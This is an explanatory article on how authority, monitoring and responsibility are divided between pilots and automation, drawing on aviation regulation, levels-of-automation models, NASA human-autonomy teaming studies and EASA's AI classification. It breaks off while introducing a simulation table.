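# Who checks whom: leader and follower roles in teams of people and automation

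## What do leader and follower mean when one of them is a machine?

A human-automation team is at least one person and at least one machine working on the same task. An airline crew and its autopilot form one, and so do a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Researchers describe these teams with words borrowed from human teams, mainly "leader" and "follower". Between people, these words imply a good deal about who decides, who obeys and who speaks up, but only some of this applies when one of the team members is a machine.

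An ordinary airline descent includes most of the leader and follower roles. The captain is legally in command. The first officer is flying this leg, but the autopilot is moving the controls. An air traffic controller clears the flight down to 8,000 feet, the first officer sets 8,000 on the autopilot's panel, and the autopilot starts the descent. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's height and path with a stored map of the ground. It sounds an alarm if the aircraft is getting too close to the ground, whether the controller, the first officer or the autopilot produced the path.

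Captain and first officer are ranks, while pilot flying and pilot monitoring are roles that a crew can swap in mid-flight. Before each leg, the commander decides which pilot will fly all or part of it, according to the SKYbrary article *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*. The other pilot watches, handles the radio and reads the checklists. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts a pilot as flying the aircraft even when the autopilot is on. Under *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory document for airlines, one pilot at a time controls the flight path, by hand or through the automation. So the first officer is the pilot flying in this descent. The captain is the pilot monitoring, who must call out any departure from the intended path and step in if the first officer does not correct it.

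Authority is the assignment to carry out a task. The first officer has authority over the flight path and has handed the task of moving the controls to the autopilot. Final authority is the right to decide when team members disagree, including the right to overrule them. It belongs to the captain, who is normally the pilot in command. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' section *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, that pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. An airline rule in the same code extends the captain's control to other crew members' duties, including those the captain holds no certificate to perform, so a person can have final authority over a task without being able to do it.

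Responsibility means being accountable for the outcome of a task, no matter who or what carries it out, and none of it passes to the autopilot. The FAA holds that pilots should be responsible for the flight path at all times. It cautions airlines against policies that deal only with the use of automation, because these can shift that responsibility onto the equipment.

Monitoring is watching a process or a teammate to notice departures from the plan. Cross-checking is the narrower task of comparing a teammate's action or value with an independent source before relying on it. The captain monitors by watching the altimeter during the descent and judging whether the aircraft will level off where it should. The captain cross-checks by comparing the 8,000 on the panel with the clearance that both pilots heard. This comparison is useful because the captain heard the clearance directly rather than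 from the first officer.

Monitoring is also not the captain's job alone. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017) lists monitoring the flight path as a duty of the pilot monitoring, while the 2022 version of the list assigns it to both pilots. In *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, also asks for more attention to the monitoring required in each of the two positions.

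### Three things "leader" can mean

On this flight deck, "leader" can refer to three different members of the team. The captain leads by holding final authority. The first officer leads the autopilot by setting its target altitude, its speed and when it starts down. The first officer's own goal came from the controller's clearance and from a plan that the captain accepted, so the same person leads in one pair and follows in another. If the terrain alarm sounds, the warning system leads by acting first. The pilots respond by climbing, and for some seconds two people are following a machine's instruction, although the captain's legal position has not changed.

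Acting first is the weakest reason to call something a leader, since a smoke alarm acts first without being in charge of anyone. It is more useful to combine the other two senses and define a leader as the team member that sets the goal of a task and normally has final authority over it, whether or not it is at the controls. A follower acts on the leader's goal or instructions, and may also have to watch and warn. By this definition, the captain leads the first officer, the first officer leads the autopilot, and the warning system is a follower even while its alarm is sounding. Sometimes one member sets the goal and another has final authority, as when a captain leaves the whole descent plan to the first officer but keeps the right to overrule it.

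Research on teams of people and artificial agents has no settled usage for "leader" and "follower". Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, describe three roles that an agent can take. A follower reacts to people's initiatives or carries out their instructions, a peer has the same decision-making authority as people, and a leader initiates or guides the team's interactions. The scheme is useful, but it mixes two criteria by defining the peer by authority and the leader by initiative. In their experiment, the robot counts as the leader because it assigns cookie-decorating jobs to the members of a virtual bakery. The researchers set the goal, which was to decorate as many cookies as possible in the time available, and wrote the rule the robot used to divide the work.

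Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments and defined leadership as functions such as choosing a direction and aligning goals. They also coded the work each member did, and found that people managed others in 20 experiments and AI systems in two, while AI systems advised in 32 and people in four. The largest cluster, 18 experiments, paired one person with one AI assistant, which typically made a recommendation that the person accepted or rejected. Which of them leads in such a pair depends on whether "leader" means the one who acts first, which is the AI, or the one who makes the final decision, which is the person.

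*AI is Here to Stay* (Kugler and Aichroth, 2026) keeps both senses by separating leadership that comes with a position in a hierarchy from leadership that people grant one another as they work. An AI system that produces an analysis unprompted can lead briefly in the second sense if the team uses it, while a human manager leads throughout in the first. The terrain alarm fits that description fairly well.

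### Four arrangements of acting and checking

Followers regularly check leaders, so knowing who leads does not tell you who checks. Either a person or a machine can act, and either can check, which gives four arrangements.

People usually check each other through callouts. In an example from the FAA, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", meaning the aircraft is slightly above the glide path to the runway, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings it back to the path. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the airline's procedures may have the pilot monitoring announce "I have control" and break off the approach. Captains and first officers can each hold either role, so a first officer may have to take control from a captain. The pilot flying also checks the pilot monitoring, for instance by pointing out that the other pilot has not armed the mode the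 approach needs.

A person checks a machine when a pilot changes an autopilot setting and then reads the display to see which mode is active. The FAA also wants crews to run "reasonableness checks", which compare a computed figure with a rule of thumb to catch gross errors. For example, a pilot who knows that a jet needs roughly three nautical miles to descend a thousand feet can spot a computed descent point that is badly wrong. If a figure looks wrong at the gate, the pilot has time to consult other sources, but close to the start of descent it may be better to fall back on a simpler and more conservative choice.

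The terrain alarm checks a person if a pilot is flying by hand towards high ground, and another machine if the autopilot is flying the aircraft there. The FAA gives another example of a machine checking a machine. An aircraft on approach sinks slightly below the glide path and loses speed, the wind-shear warning sounds, and the flight guidance responds by switching automatically to commands for escaping the wind shear. The pilot flying decides not to interfere, and in doing so judges whether the machines are right.

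All four can run at once, as they do in the descent. They differ in what the checker may do about an error. A pilot monitoring can take the controls, but an ordinary terrain alarm can only sound a warning.

### How checking became part of the job

Airline crews did not always treat checking one another as a duty. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe the early captains as solo performers, whose selection and culture rewarded independence. Larger aircraft brought larger crews, but members still focused on their individual tasks. Then aircraft became more reliable, and most of the remaining accidents were related to the crew. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while its crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear indicator. A simulator study published in 1979 linked the captain's leadership and communication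 style to the whole crew's performance. During the 1980s, industry and government developed training based on that idea. It became known as crew resource management (CRM), which means using all available information, equipment and people to fly safely and efficiently.

The first courses borrowed from business schools and focused on personality, and pilots did not much like them. The parts that lasted were habits an instructor can observe. For example, before changing an autopilot mode, a pilot states the change aloud, the other pilot confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. Because individuals will make errors, the training prepares the crew as a whole to catch them. Junior members learn to offer information without being asked, but one person remains in charge.

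The official vocabulary moved in the same direction. Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) says this term "misses the point" because studies of crews, accident data and pilots' own experience all pointed to that pilot's importance as a monitor. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *Pilot monitoring* (2022) now requires any airline pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

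Shively and colleagues think automation designers now have to work out how to make full use of every member of the team, as aviation did forty years earlier. Automation can fail catastrophically outside the conditions its designers planned for, so people have to monitor it. Newer systems can also suggest courses of action and track what the operator is doing, so people and automation can monitor each other. Shively and colleagues propose "working agreements", which fix in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation might follow a route on its own until it detects a possible hazard, then ask the operator whether to proceed.

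Not everything carries over from human crews. Fear of contradicting a captain, one of the problems CRM was meant to solve, does not affect automation. But the captain may still not listen, and a machine has no obvious equivalent of a touch on the shoulder. The paper proposes a programme for research and design and includes no trial of it.

### Teammate or tool

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, think that some machines can be teammates, while others are only tools. They class an autopilot as a tool because its function is rigid and the pilot can easily verify it. They contrast it with an autonomous drone that replaces a fighter pilot's wingman. The pilot cannot predict the drone's every move and has to rely on it for help when needed. They list five requirements for such a team. The machine must have the capability and authority to act, it must communicate,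 and it must make its intentions understandable. The person and the machine must also share a picture of the task and depend on each other's work. They add that good teammates adapt to each other, and that one side should not have to do all the adjusting.

The reviewed evidence is suggestive at best. In one survey of workers who used technology they considered intelligent, about a third called it a teammate, but the survey measured their perceptions, not whether such teams catch more errors. In a simulated drone mission, teams with one artificial member performed as well as all-human teams of novices, though they volunteered less information to one another. Effective teams tend to volunteer information.

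The sceptical reply comes from research on nuclear control rooms. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, compared the principles of good human teamwork with what automation can do, and concluded that most of the principles apply poorly to machines. Neither appeals to team spirit nor good leadership changes a machine's output. Most importantly, designers can give automation the authority to act, but people remain responsible.

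Part of this is now outdated, because the automation they had in mind could not depart from its programming, while AI agents built since then can handle many situations nobody programmed them for. The point about responsibility has held up better, because it concerns who is responsible for the result, not what the machine can do. Kugler and Aichroth imagine workplaces in which AI is an equal partner and may even lead, but they still leave legal and ethical responsibility with people.

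The two camps mostly judge different properties. Lyons and colleagues look at how the person's work and the machine's depend on each other and at how the person regards the machine, while Joe and colleagues give more weight to whether a team member can be held accountable. A first officer passes both tests, but a machine can pass the first and fail the second. Existing definitions do not establish which test should count, and Hughes and Habli struggled to find a concrete example in existing reviews of the point at which an AI stops being a mere tool.

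People and automation can check each other before anyone settles what "leader" and "follower" mean for a machine. Even under the principles that Joe and colleagues reproduce for nuclear plants, people monitor automation for errors, and automation monitors people and warns them when an error is likely. The practical risk of the word "teammate" is that it leads people to expect a machine to behave like a human colleague. A human colleague will usually keep trying when a situation is unfamiliar, and an operator who expects the same of a machine may be relying on it in just the conditions its designers never considered.

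## How do models of human-automation teams divide authority?

Designers of teams of people and machines must decide, for each task, who may start an action, who may veto it, and who should be watching. Researchers have proposed models for making these decisions since the 1970s. Most of the models are clear about who may start or veto an action, but they differ a good deal in how fully they cover who should be watching.

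One decision can illustrate all of the models. Suppose an airliner in cruise loses one of its hydraulic systems, which weakens its brakes. The captain is flying, the first officer is monitoring, and they need a diversion airport, somewhere to land other than the planned destination. One airport is 60 nautical miles away but has a short, wet runway. Another is 140 nautical miles away and has a long, dry runway and a maintenance base. An onboard planning program can rank airports, load a route and, if its designers allow it, have the autopilot fly there. The airline's dispatcher follows the flight from the ground. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues explain in *Human-Automation Teaming* that the captain and dispatcher share responsibility for the flight and must both consent to a change of plan.

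### Levels of automation

The best-known model came from research on unmanned submersibles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten ways in which a person and a computer could divide a decision, from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. The table takes the slightly revised list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000 and applies it to the diversion.

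| Level | What the planner does | Who starts the diversion | Who can veto it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Pilot | Pilot |
| 2–4 | Lists every option (2), a few (3) or one (4) | Pilot | Pilot |
| 5 | Proposes an airport and goes there if the pilot approves | Pilot, by approving | Pilot |
| 6 | Proposes an airport and goes there unless the pilot objects within a set time | Planner | Pilot, until the time runs out |
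| 7 | Diverts, then tells the pilot | Planner | Nobody |
| 8–9 | Diverts, and tells the pilot only if asked (8) or if it selects to do so (9) | Planner | Nobody |
| 10 | Diverts and ignores the pilot | Planner | Nobody |

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, because it changes what happens when the crew does nothing. If both pilots are busy with the hydraulic checklist and miss the planner's message, the aircraft stays on course at level 5 but turns towards the planner's choice at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the scale does not specify whether the pilot can reverse the diversion afterwards.

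The scale does not assign the job of watching to anyone, so the table has no column for it. The veto at level 6 is useful only if somebody reads the message in time. At level 8, the pilot has to suspect that something has happened before asking about it.

A single number also can't show how the level of automation differs between parts of a job. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The planner might collect weather reports and calculate landing distances automatically, but only suggest an airport and wait for approval before loading the route. Another planner might leave the data collection to the crew and then load a route without approval.

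Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to judge each combination first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes could be. On this view, a planner can do most of the gathering and analysis if it does them reliably, but there is less reason to let it choose the airport, because a bad choice could put the aircraft off the end of a runway. The model includes the possibility that automation may weaken a person's monitoring, but monitoring is still not a task assigned to a particular person.

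### Management by consent and by exception

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described the division of authority from the point of view of a pilot managing a machine. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) set out a range of arrangements between hand flying and fully autonomous operation. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to agree, while under management by exception it acts unless the person stops it. These two arrangements correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6.

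With consent, the planner displays the far airport and waits. The crew has to respond before the aircraft turns, so someone will at least glance at the proposal, but a pilot can press "accept" without comparing the landing distance with the runway length. With exception, the planner starts the diversion itself and the crew can veto it. This saves a step when the planner is right but depends on the crew noticing when it is wrong. In the hydraulic failure, the aircraft has plenty of fuel, so the crew loses little by stopping to approve. Consent is more of a burden when one person has to approve many actions in quick succession.

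Billings addressed monitoring more explicitly than the levels of automation do. He held that pilots must be able to monitor the automation, the automation should monitor the pilots, and each needs to know the other's intentions. If the captain chose the near airport, a planner built on these principles would warn that the aircraft could not stop on the runway there, but the captain would still make the final decision.

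### Delegation through a playbook

In models based on levels or management styles, the designer usually fixes authority in advance. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), wanted the operator to be able to set it during the work, as a supervisor gives some subordinates detailed orders and others only a goal. They borrowed the idea of a playbook from sport, where a team rehearses its plays beforehand so that the person in charge can start a whole plan by giving its name and a few details.

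For the hydraulic failure, the captain might call a "reduced braking" play and leave the rest to the planner. With more time, the captain could add that the runway must be dry and at least 2,500 metres long, and that the planner must request approval before leaving cruise altitude. The person starts the play, and the machine can then start steps within it. The person can veto a step as it comes up, or rule it out when calling the play. A play can also assign monitoring tasks. For example, the planner could track the weather at the chosen airport while the first officer tracks the remaining hydraulic pressure.

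Working with NASA, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues gave operators at an experimental ground station 13 plays for diverting flights in events such as bad weather, system failures and medical emergencies (*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*). Calling a play started a program that ranked airports, using weights suited to the event, and opened a checklist showing the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. In one example of a medical emergency, the program gave extra weight to arrival time and medical care. It ranked Cheyenne first because there was a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the runway. Operators who disagreed with the weights could change them and run the ranking again.

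The playbook approach works only if someone has already written a suitable play. A crew with a hydraulic leak and smoke in the cabin may find two applicable plays that favour different airports. Brandt and colleagues described their plays as simple checklists and planned to add branch points and varying levels of automation.

### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, starts from how team members depend on each other. The designer breaks a job into small tasks and asks, for each one, who can perform it and who can support the performer. A performer may be able to do the task alone, with less than full reliability, only with help, or not at all. Support may be essential, or it may make the work quicker or more reliable. The designer then has to make sure that the performer and supporter can observe, predict and influence each other's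 actions.

A small version for the diversion could look like this:

| Task | Performer | Supporter | What the support adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate landing distance with weakened brakes | Planner | First officer, using the aircraft manual | May catch a wrong input |
| Collect weather and runway reports | Planner | Dispatcher | May know of a closure missing from the data |
| Choose the airport | Captain | Planner and first officer | A ranking saves time, and a second opinion may catch an oversight |
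| Agree the change of destination | Captain | Dispatcher | Essential, since both must consent |
| Obtain a clearance | First officer | Air traffic controller | Essential, since the controller issues it |
| Load the route | Planner | First officer | Compares the route with the clearance |
| Fly the route | Autopilot | Captain and first officer | Catch departures from the route |

Of the models so far, only this one routinely lists the checker beside the performer. The table also shows that the first officer appears in five of the seven rows and cannot do all of those jobs at once, a problem that a level would hide. The designer could give one of the jobs to the dispatcher, or have the planner hold the route until the first officer has time to compare it with the clearance.

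Analyzing a full flight with this method would need a table with a great many rows, and the designer has to estimate how reliable each performer will be, often before the system exists. The table also doesn't establish who has final authority. It lists the first officer as a supporter in choosing the airport, but a separate rule has to establish that the captain can overrule the first officer.

### NASA's teaming model and the 12-pilot test

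NASA's model grew out of research on flying airliners with one pilot on board and help from the ground. In an early experiment, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and at separate stations. When apart, the pilots seemed less sure who had control of the aircraft and who was entering an altitude. Pilots sitting together can settle this with a nod. For separated pilots, the researchers built displays that showed who was responsible for what. When they then added more automation, participants distrusted it and could not tell why it made its recommendations.

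The model that Battiste and colleagues developed in response has three parts. Transparency means the operator can see the reasoning behind a recommendation. Two-way communication lets the operator and the automation exchange goals, reasons and levels of confidence. Under human-directed execution, the operator can delegate tasks, but a person takes the final action. In the diversion, the automation monitors the aircraft's systems and the weather and raises an alert. The pilot starts the process by calling a play, examines the planner's reasons, and accepts or rejects the airport it recommends. The pilot and the automation monitor each other, although the automation monitors the aircraft more than the pilot's judgement.

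The first trial with these features took place at the ground station. Four dispatchers and two pilots each followed about 30 simulated aircraft and handled around six diversions in each of two sessions, one with the features and one without. All six preferred having the features. Brandt and colleagues found that participants were more confident in their chosen diversions with the features (an average of 7.8 out of 9) than without them (6.3). Participants did not rate the planner's recommendations as significantly more acceptable with the features, and some were reluctant to let the planner choose for them.

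The researchers then moved the tools to a tablet in a flight simulator and recruited 12 airline pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios of about 15 minutes, three with the features and three without, at three levels of difficulty. Half the pilots flew with the features first. Both versions recommended airports, but the features also let pilots see the factors behind the ranking, change their weights with sliders and use an electronic checklist instead of a paper one.

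Pilots rated their workload and their awareness of the situation after every scenario, and their trust in the automation after each set of three. None of these ratings differed significantly between the two versions, yet the pilots clearly preferred having the features. Cover, Reichlen and colleagues also report in *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* that pilots favoured the features overall. Battiste and colleagues state in their abstract that pilots reported a lower workload, although the workload ratings did not differ significantly. Pilots may have said that the features made the job easier when asked to compare the two versions directly, even though their scores for individual flights did not show it.

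The pilots' behavior is more informative about authority than their preferences. They took about the same time to deal with each event in both versions. Most of the 12 made little or no use of the sliders, which were meant to let them negotiate with the planner. Five never moved them, and two more did so in only one scenario. In the most serious events, four pilots rejected every recommendation when they had the features, and three did so without them. The pilots were willing to use their veto, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the features affected this.

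The pilots' preference for the tools does not show that they chose better airports with them, since some may just have liked having an electronic checklist instead of a paper one. It also does not show that they would have noticed a bad recommendation, because a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing too. Battiste and colleagues credit the features with raising trust when the automation deserves it and lowering trust when it does not. To test that, researchers would have to vary the quality of the recommendations, for example by sometimes ranking an airport with too short a runway first, and count how many pilots accepted it with and without the explanation.

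### Authority that moves during the task

In some models, control passes between person and machine during a task. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of doing this, mainly in robotic arms, rehabilitation machines and devices that people control through muscle or brain signals. One side can keep control throughout a phase of the task, or control can switch at a set point. The two sides can also control different parts of a movement at once, as when a person positions a robotic hand and the robot adjusts its grip.

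The most fluid arrangement blends their commands continuously:

*u*<sub>final</sub> = (1 − α) *u*<sub>human</sub> + α *u*<sub>AI</sub>

Here *u* is a command, such as a speed or an angle, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose a pilot commands a bank of 10 degrees to the left, the automation commands 10 degrees to the right, and α is 0.3. The result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 degrees to the left. Both sides have influenced the bank without getting the angle they commanded, and the pilot has to work out why the aircraft is turning so gently. Blending doesn't help in choosing an airport, because two airports can't be averaged.

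Farhadi and colleagues still regard the person as the leader, who sets the goals, makes the strategic decisions and monitors the machine. But in many of the systems they review, α changes automatically, for example as the machine's estimate of what the person wants becomes more certain. The power to change α is then itself a form of authority. Miller and Parasuraman warned that systems that adapt on their own take away the person's authority to delegate, and Battiste and colleagues repeat the warning.

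Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, argued that no fixed assignment of final authority is best in every case, and that the machine should be able to decide when the person cannot respond in time. He based this conclusion on mathematical models of his main example, the rejected take-off, and reviewed the work in *Adaptive Automation* (2003). Every airliner take-off has a decision speed, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the crew can still stop on the runway, but above it they have to continue. Suppose the aircraft is gaining four knots a second and an engine fails four knots below V1. The crew has one second to notice, decide and begin to stop. If they need two seconds, they will be braking above V1 and may run off the end of the runway. A machine could react well within one second.

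Inagaki and his colleagues also proposed a level between 6 and 7 on Sheridan's scale, at which the machine acts immediately and announces the action as it does so. The person has no time to veto the action but knows what the aircraft is doing.

The argument depends on the machine being right about the failure. Stopping from high speed is dangerous, so a false engine warning could lead the machine to cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The captain would also be answerable for a decision they had no chance to influence. And if control passes according to the machine's estimate of the time left, the crew may not know who is in charge. Supporters can answer part of this by having the crew agree to the rule before take-off, as in a play. People then decide when the machine may act, but the engine warning is no more reliable.

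In the hydraulic failure, the crew has many minutes to choose a diversion airport, so lack of time is a poor reason to let the planner choose it. There would be a better reason if the pilots were unconscious. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified for a small aircraft in 2020, can select an airport and land there if the pilot is incapacitated.

### Classifying authority in 2026

Two recent schemes sort human-machine work by who has authority. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), the more general of the two, starts with 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers and sorts them into categories. It marks each category as human-led, robot-led, shared or some combination of the three. It matches human-led work to levels 1 to 4 on Sheridan's scale, shared work to levels 5 and 6, and robot-led work to levels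 7 to 10.

Their account of failures fits the diversion well. Detecting the failure is robot-led, choosing the response is typically human-led, and carrying it out is shared. The aircraft would detect the loss of hydraulic pressure, the captain would choose the airport, and crew and autopilot would fly there together. The labels are less informative for broader areas of work, since three of the six main categories carry all three labels. The five experts the researchers interviewed also questioned the assumption that control mostly runs from person to robot. They said a robot may need to guide a person or briefly take over when there are errors or time pressure.

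The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems to decide what evidence a manufacturer must supply before one can fly. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without interacting with the user or contributing to a decision. At level 1, it assists the person. At level 2, it can decide or act automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

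EASA's concept paper of March 2024 describes authority in more detail. At level 1, the user makes the decisions and carries out all the actions. At level 2, the system can have some authority, but the user keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At level 3, the system has full authority to make and implement decisions. A person monitors it remotely at level 3A, and no user is involved at level 3B. A planner that only ranks airports would be at level 1, and one that also loads and flies the route under the crew's supervision would be at level 2.

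The two schemes can classify the same system differently. A planner might divert the aircraft first and inform the crew afterwards, while leaving them able to cancel the diversion. Mavridou and colleagues would call this system robot-led because it acts without approval. Under EASA's rules, it could still belong to level 2 if the crew directs and oversees it. EASA gives more weight to the power to override an action than to the power to start it, so it matters a great deal whether the crew would notice the diversion in time to cancel it.

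EASA is still working on level 3. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper that extends it to operations in which the user is remote or absent, and accepted comments until August 12. EASA had already acknowledged in its 2024 paper that giving the machine full authority would require reexamining who is accountable.

Pilots' representatives object well before that point. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, wants people to remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 2 appears to give AI that authority. EASA defends its approach by saying that the evidence and oversight a system needs depend on its level of authority and the harm it could do.

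### The case against levels, and for them

Critics of levels of automation object that the levels describe what the machine does but don't specify how the person checks it. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board recommended that the military stop using levels, partly because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. Bradshaw and Johnson, who helped to develop coactive design, have been among the most persistent critics.

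Two level 6 planners show why this matters. In one aircraft, the proposed diversion appears in front of the first officer, and the airline's manual requires the first officer to read out the runway length before the time limit expires. In the other, the proposal appears on a display page that neither pilot has open. Both crews can veto the diversion, but only the first crew is likely to do so when it needs to.

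The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected have a similar gap. Their first collection contained nine requirements for the robot to monitor the person's performance and none for anyone to monitor the robot's. It also contained 35 requirements to make the system's status visible, so people would often have had the information, but that helps only if someone is assigned to check it. A second collection of 448 requirements from other sources included 15 on monitoring the person and six that involved assessing the robot. Only four dealt with overriding the robot or shutting it down.

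Defenders reply that levels do predict how people will perform, even though they were never meant to describe each role completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. For the diversion planner, that is the step from calculating landing distances to choosing the airport. A designer who knows only the level can therefore partly predict how hard the checking will be.

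Levels are also practical for regulators. EASA needs a few categories that apply to thousands of products, and it could hardly base its requirements on a separate coactive table for each one. A manufacturer or an airline can still add the missing duty to a level. For the second of the two planners, that would mean moving the message to a display the crew always has in view and naming the pilot who must check the runway length before the aircraft turns.

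## Why does giving a machine a task create monitoring work?

A pilot who hands a task to the autopilot is still accountable for the outcome. Researchers call this an authority-responsibility mismatch, meaning that one agent performs a task while another is accountable for its outcome. The mismatch creates monitoring work because anyone accountable for another agent's work has a reason to watch it. Designers can easily miss this work because their lists of who does what usually cover only the original tasks.

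### The double bind

The idea comes from David Woods's article on computer advisers, *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), which described a hypothetical expert program of a kind some engineers were then building. The user enters the data the program asks for, the program produces a solution, and the user can accept or override it. The user is responsible for the result but may have little basis for judging it, because the program did the reasoning.

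Woods thought that such a user might always reject the program's answers, if necessary by finding reasons to call it unreliable, or might give up deciding and accept them all, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. He called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". A person who refers a problem to a human specialist usually avoids it, because the specialist takes over the responsibility along with the work.

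One of his examples came from circuit design. A program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected, and the engineer has to finish the job. The engineer doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did, so has to rethink the whole layout.

Woods was concerned that the responsible person could not overrule the machine in practice. He was reasoning from an imagined system, although he cited reports of the same problem with simpler decision aids and in an automated steel mill. Later researchers credited him with the idea but emphasized the extra work of watching the machine, which arises even when overruling it is easy.

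### The mismatch rule

Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, turned the idea into a rule that a computer can apply. For each task f, let A(f) be the agent that performs it and R(f) the agent accountable for its outcome. The rule is then:

If A(f) ≠ R(f), every execution of f adds one monitoring action for R(f) and one transfer of information to R(f).

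The transfer is necessary because nobody can check an altitude without seeing or hearing it. The altitude could come from a display, a radio message or a callout from the other pilot.

Suppose a descent involves 10 clearances from air traffic control and 40 waypoint changes (waypoints are the points that define the route), and the pilot is accountable for all of them. A pilot who handles everything performs 50 actions. If a computer takes over the waypoint changes, the pilot handles the 10 clearances and checks the 40 changes, which is still 50 actions. The computer performs 40 more, so the team performs 90 actions to fly the same descent.

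More generally, let n(f) be the number of times that the team performs task f. The number of actions for agent i is then

W(i) = Σ n(f), summed over every task f for which A(f) = i or R(f) = i.

An agent that is accountable for every task therefore has the same number of actions however much it delegates, though checking may be easier than doing. Real pilots look at the route every so often, not after every change. The rule is therefore best read as a count of the checks that accountability could require, and a crew will usually make fewer.

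Monitoring is only part of the work that delegation adds. In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which a job requires no matter who does it, from teamwork, which coordinates the agents that share the job. A pilot who controls the airspeed by hand does taskwork. With an automatic throttle, the pilot has to enter a target speed, which is teamwork because the aircraft could fly without anyone entering one. Checking that the throttle holds that speed is also teamwork.

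The mismatch rule applies equally to people, so a captain who is accountable for a descent that the first officer flies has to monitor it.

### Why responsibility stays with the pilot

In US aviation, the law largely settles who R(f) is. Section 91.3 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight, with no exception for automation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, it also lets the pilot break the other general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also makes the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft. On a strict reading, every flying task that a designer gives to a machine is therefore a mismatch.

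Pritchett, who now heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticised this arrangement in a talk at an American aerospace conference. According to Aerospace America (2026), she said that pilots, including remote pilots, can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. She objected to designs in which the machine operates freely while a person has to spot subtle problems and take over at once. The person may not be able to see everything that matters, and may rarely have practised the situation.

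She also disputed the argument that aviation needs more autonomy because pilots make so many errors. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots typically deal with them routinely. Accident statistics include the cases pilots fail to handle but leave out the far more numerous ones they handle successfully. This is a good reason to keep a capable pilot in charge, but it doesn't establish how much of a machine's work that pilot should check.

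Section 91.3 makes the pilot accountable but doesn't specify how often to check the autopilot. An accountable pilot monitors it out of prudence, and one who trusted a very reliable machine could reasonably check it less.

### A simulated descent into Los Angeles

Researchers at Georgia Tech tried to measure this extra work in a project for NASA that ran from 2006 to 2010. Pritchett led the project at first, and *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, by Eric Johnson, reports the final results. The team built a simulation framework called Work Models that Compute, which describes a job separately from the agents that do it, so researchers can give the same job to different combinations of people and machines.

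The model starts with a list of actions, such as extending the flaps or confirming the target altitude, and the quantities that each action reads or changes. The researchers choose an allocation, which assigns the actions to the pilot or the automation and adds the teamwork the division requires. During a run, the program carries out whichever action is due first, updates the simulated flight and calculates when that action is next due. For example, a pilot who plans ahead checks progress towards a waypoint more often as the aircraft approaches it. The program counts the actions and adds up how long they take.

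The simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747-400 with one pilot. Each flight began at 31,000 feet, about 30 nautical miles before the descent, and followed a published arrival route until the aircraft was 150 feet above sea level on its final approach. The researchers compared four ways of dividing the work. The flight management computer in the table stores the route and calculates the path.

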